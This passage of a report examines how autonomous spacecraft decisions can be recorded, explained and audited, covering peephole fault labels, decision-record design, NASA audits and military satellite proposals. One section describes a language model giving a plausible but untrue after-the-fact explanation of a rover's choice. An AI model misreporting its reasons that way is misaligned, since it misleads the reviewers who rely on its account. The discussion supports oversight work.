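3. It converts these likelihoods into probabilities for labels that people understand, such as the type of fault or the wheel affected.

The last step calculates the probability of each label as *p* = *Ud*, where *d* lists the probabilities of the clusters and *U* records how often each label occurred in each cluster when engineers knew the right answer. Suppose there are two clusters, and an alarm is 80 per cent likely to belong to the first and 20 per cent to the second. If sudden steps in the signal made up 90 per cent of the first cluster and 10 per cent of the second, the probability of a step is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 74 per cent.

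The network itself detected artificial faults almost perfectly. In nine of ten tests, it scored a faulty stretch of signal higher than a normal one essentially every time, and in the other it did so 97 per cent of the time. But the researchers made the disturbances as strong as the normal signal, and a worn bearing may at first produce much weaker ones.

The peepholes were less reliable. They separated most types of fault when a disturbance affected all 16 measurements, but did worse when it affected only one wheel. They identified the right wheel for noise and sudden spikes, but for the other three types of fault they were strongly biased towards the first wheel. An operator who trusted that label could switch off a healthy wheel. Capelli and colleagues reasonably count finding this bias as a benefit of their method, since engineers can look for it before launch. They also tried the method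 on one real fault, and the label matched the wheel data.

They describe the extra computing as marginal but give no measured time, memory or power use on a flight computer. A rough count supports this description. The 50 clusters each need a table of 50 by 50 numbers, or 125,000 in all, which is about 6 per cent of the network's two million parameters, although the first step needs more. The second program runs only after an alarm, which saves power but leaves operators with no explanation when the network misses a fault.

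### What a decision record should contain

Peepholes and planner messages help only if the spacecraft stores them with the facts of the decision. The Space Review's *Decisions without deciders*, a 2026 article about military space systems, proposes recording at least what the system observed, its confidence, the options it had and their scores, and the model version. The article's proposed contract requirement adds the authority claimed for the action. A spacecraft should also record the limits in force, because operators may change them between decisions.

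The table applies this to the earlier example of a rover that chooses rocks for its spectrometer. The details are invented.

| Entry | Example | What a reviewer can check |
|---|---|---|
| Observed state and confidence | Image 4412; dust on the lens; 70 per cent confidence that rock B is layered | Whether the decision was poor or only the information |
| Options and scores | Rock A 58, rock B 62, rock C 31 | Whether a better choice was available |
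| Model version | Version 3, with a digital fingerprint of the file | Whether the approved model was running |
| Limits in force | Daylight; targets within 3 metres; no arm movement | Whether the choice stayed within the operating envelope |
| Authority relied on | The mission manager's approval 27, valid for 90 days | Who must answer, and whether the approval had expired |

A digital fingerprint is a short code calculated from a file, and almost any change to the file produces a different code. It can confirm that an archived model is the one that flew, but nobody can rebuild a lost model from it. If a model adapts on board, the spacecraft therefore has to save the changed parameters as well. SpIRIT's logs, for instance, recorded a change in its cloud detector's outputs but not its cause.

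Such a record can be small. A hundred measurements at 4 bytes each, 50 options at 16 bytes each, 20 limits at 8 bytes each, two 32-byte fingerprints and a 16-byte approval number come to 1,440 bytes. Even if each record takes 2 kilobytes, 1,000 decisions a day produce 2 megabytes, or 16 million bits, which a link of 500 kilobits a second can carry in 32 seconds.

The images used to make the decisions are much larger. At 6.5 megabytes each, 1,000 images would take about 29 hours to send over the same link, longer than the day in which the rover took them. The spacecraft could instead send ten chosen at random, which would take about 17 minutes, and store the rest for as long as it has room. The random choice matters because reviewers who see only the alarms and the successes cannot estimate how often the model is wrong.

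A steering network that issues a command every second makes 86,400 decisions a day. Full records of these decisions would total about 173 megabytes and take 46 minutes to send. A mission might store all the records for a few days but send only a summary, plus the full records from around the time of any intervention by runtime assurance.

### Explanations written by another model

The Space Review's article on decision records argues against saving less data and asking a language model afterwards why the spacecraft acted as it did. Although this may seem easier, the article says that a second model produces "a plausible account rather than a true one".

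Suppose a rover skips a rock because glare lowered the rock's score. A language model that receives only the picture and the decision might write that the rock was too small. The language model had no access to the calculation, so it could only suggest a reason that fitted the result. This one seems plausible because geologists do skip small rocks and nothing in the picture rules it out. Training can make the problem worse if people reward explanations they find convincing, since they usually cannot tell which ones are true.

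Engineers can test the explanation if they have the original image and the exact model version. They can rerun the model on two edited copies of the image, one with the rock enlarged and one with the glare removed. If the larger rock still scores badly and removing the glare raises the score, size was not the reason. Without the image and the model, they can judge only whether the explanation sounds right. A peephole is a better starting point because it comes from the network's own signals, but engineers need to test its labels too.

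### Who answers for the software's behaviour

Castano and colleagues point out in their 2023 paper that onboard planning software takes over some of the ground's authority to give commands. People remain accountable for the results. JPL's study proposes a new role, the autonomy engineer, who would be responsible for the whole autonomous system's behaviour and would explain it to scientists and other operators.

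That gives a review board someone to ask about the software, but it is less clear whom to ask about a particular set of goals. In the 2021 workflow, the team reviews the predictions together and sends the goals once it agrees. A mission could assign that decision to the mission planner, who already oversees the combined plan, and record the planner's name with each upload.

Operators also exercise authority when they set limits. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (2025), which covers a US Air Force research programme, describes a screen on which operators set the limits for runtime assurance and drag them into order of priority. A timeline is meant to show when and why runtime assurance intervened. The order matters if keeping clear of another satellite conflicts with saving fuel, so the decision record should include the order and who set it. The researchers have not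 yet established whether the screen helps operators know when to trust the software.

The Aerospace Corporation has tried a broader approach, a framework of good practice for building trust into every phase of an AI system's life. In *Space Applications of a Trusted AI Framework*, Mandrake, Doran and colleagues (2022) report applying it to two JPL projects and interviewing JPL staff who develop autonomous systems. One project, MAARS, is a set of programs meant to make rovers safer and more productive. The other, OWLS, combines instruments that would look for life on an icy moon with software that decides which data to send to Earth first.

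After the trial, Amini, Ono and colleagues (2022) revised the framework for space missions in *Adapting a Trusted AI Framework to Space Mission Autonomy*. In their version, the level of trust a system needs depends on how critical it is to the mission and who has a stake in it. This is sensible, but somebody has to decide how critical a function is, and a project team under pressure may be tempted to choose the lower level.

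Staff from Aerospace and JPL wrote both papers. They could learn from two projects whether engineers can use the advice, but not whether it prevents bad decisions. Testing that would require comparing years of results from missions that used the framework with results from similar missions that did not. The Aerospace Corporation (2026) lists the framework among its current work on mission-critical AI, which is evidence that the framework is in use, but not that it is effective.

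### What government auditors found at NASA

An agency needs to know which learned models it has before it can check who is accountable for them. From June 2022 to March 2023, NASA's Office of Inspector General, the agency's internal watchdog, examined whether NASA knew which models it had, for the report *NASA's Management of Its Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2023). The auditors reviewed policies and interviewed officials at headquarters, three NASA centres and other agencies.

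Auditors found that NASA had three definitions of AI and that staff reported systems according to their own understanding of it. NASA usually manages AI as part of larger projects, so it had no central list and had to ask users what AI they had. The first inventory took two years. The final version, seven months later, had 84 per cent fewer entries. Officials attributed the drop to removing planned and proposed projects. The auditors could not reproduce the inventory.

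The audit report describes AutoNav, Perseverance's driving software, as using machine-learning algorithms, but JPL does not describe AutoNav as a learned model. Two officials who relied on different accounts could produce different lists of the learned models on Mars.

NASA officials argued that existing engineering, science and software procedures were adequate, and that a separate process for AI would add bureaucracy and discourage innovation. They may be right for a single spacecraft, because the project's own engineers know what is on board, but an outside forum cannot ask about a model it does not know exists. The Inspector General recommended a single definition of AI, an inventory based on that definition, a classification to help NASA apply security rules, and a way to track spending. NASA fully or partly agreed with the recommendations.

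The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, compared the AI inventories of 23 civilian agencies with federal requirements in *Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Twenty agencies reported about 1,200 uses of AI, of which about 200 were in operation. Fifteen of the 20 gave incomplete or inaccurate information.

GAO told NASA to correct its inventory and to finish a plan for either bringing each AI application into line with a 2020 presidential order or retiring it. One of the order's principles is that agencies clearly define and assign human roles and responsibilities for AI. GAO's page lists both recommendations as open, but its latest note on NASA dates from May 2024, when NASA expected to finish by December of that year.

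In January 2026, GAO's *Chief Information Officer Open Recommendations* reported that NASA had still not fully met federal requirements for event logging. Those logs cover computer security, not decisions on spacecraft. But decision records end up on ground computers, and investigators may later need the logs to check whether anyone altered the records.

Neither office examined individual onboard decisions. Their findings are good evidence that NASA had trouble listing its AI, but not that any mission supervised its software badly.

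### Two proposals for military satellites

Military operators may have less time to decide than scientists do, and an opponent may be trying to cut their link. Two 2026 articles in The Space Review propose settling questions of authority before a crisis.

*Decisions without deciders* is mainly about software that allocates satellite services. In a crisis, such software might determine which military unit or hospital stays connected. The article recommends that the US Department of Defense require decision records in its contracts, score bidders on them and require a demonstration before accepting a system. It also calls for agreed priorities among users, with compensation for companies that lose revenue. Finally, it recommends naming an authority who can order or override an allocation in a declared emergency and must answer for that decision.

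Contracts are a practical place to begin, because a supplier has little reason to build a feature that the buyer did not request. They also matter more as governments buy more AI. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) reports that US federal agencies more than doubled their use of AI from 2023 to 2024.

The other article, *Space autonomy needs an authority architecture before 2027*, concerns satellites that might dodge or confront an attacker. It calls for military doctrine to set the thresholds beyond which a satellite may act alone and to specify who is responsible when it acts wrongly. For periods without contact, it proposes "deferred accountability", in which the satellite records every autonomous decision in a form that nobody can secretly alter, and the chain of command reviews the records once contact resumes.

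The article opens with a satellite in geosynchronous orbit that has only seconds to escape, and cites a "massive light-time delay" as the reason humans are kept out of the decision. But from that orbit, about 35,800 kilometres up, a signal takes only about 0.12 seconds each way. The article also cites jamming and the time people need to understand a threat and obtain approval, which are much better reasons. It promotes its author's own framework, AUTHREX, but reports no test of it.

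Fixed thresholds have a weakness unrelated to delay or jamming. An opponent who learns that a satellite moves whenever another object comes within 10 kilometres can make it waste fuel by approaching repeatedly. A vaguer threshold would be harder to exploit, but reviewers would also find it harder to tell whether the satellite had obeyed it.

Review by the chain of command is also a limited form of accountability, because the officers who examine a decision may belong to the organisation that set the threshold. The agencies in the accident cases likewise investigated their own missions. Neither article reports a trial, so neither provides evidence that the arrangements it argues for would work under attack.

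### The case against recording everything

Decision records compete with science data for downlink capacity. In the earlier calculation, a day's records take 32 seconds to send, which is trivial for a spacecraft with hours of contact at 500 kilobits a second. SpIRIT, however, could send down only about a megabyte a day, so the same records would have filled its link for two days. Recording also uses storage and power, and requires testing. *Decisions without deciders* calls the paperwork the cheaper half of the job, but gives no figures.

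Reading 1,000 decision records at a minute each would take one person nearly 17 hours, so a team that promises to review every decision will probably stop doing so. It would do better to review every serious intervention and a random sample of the rest.

A spacecraft can store a cryptographic hash of each record in the next one, so that if someone changes an old record, the hashes no longer match. This protects a record only after the spacecraft has written it, so if a faulty sensor gave a wrong reading, the record will preserve the error.

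Operators may also have reasons to keep few records. A detailed record can prove that a company took care, but it can also help the other side in a lawsuit. A military record of observations, options and thresholds would help an enemy work out what a satellite can detect and what makes it move. A company's record might expose how its model works.

Secrecy is a better reason to restrict who reads the records than to avoid making them. An operator could keep the records encrypted and deposit only a cryptographic fingerprint of each day's records with an outside body. If a dispute arose, a court or an inspector with security clearance could open the records and check that nobody had changed them since. The operator would have to accept this arrangement before launch, because it would have little reason to agree once the records might be used against it.
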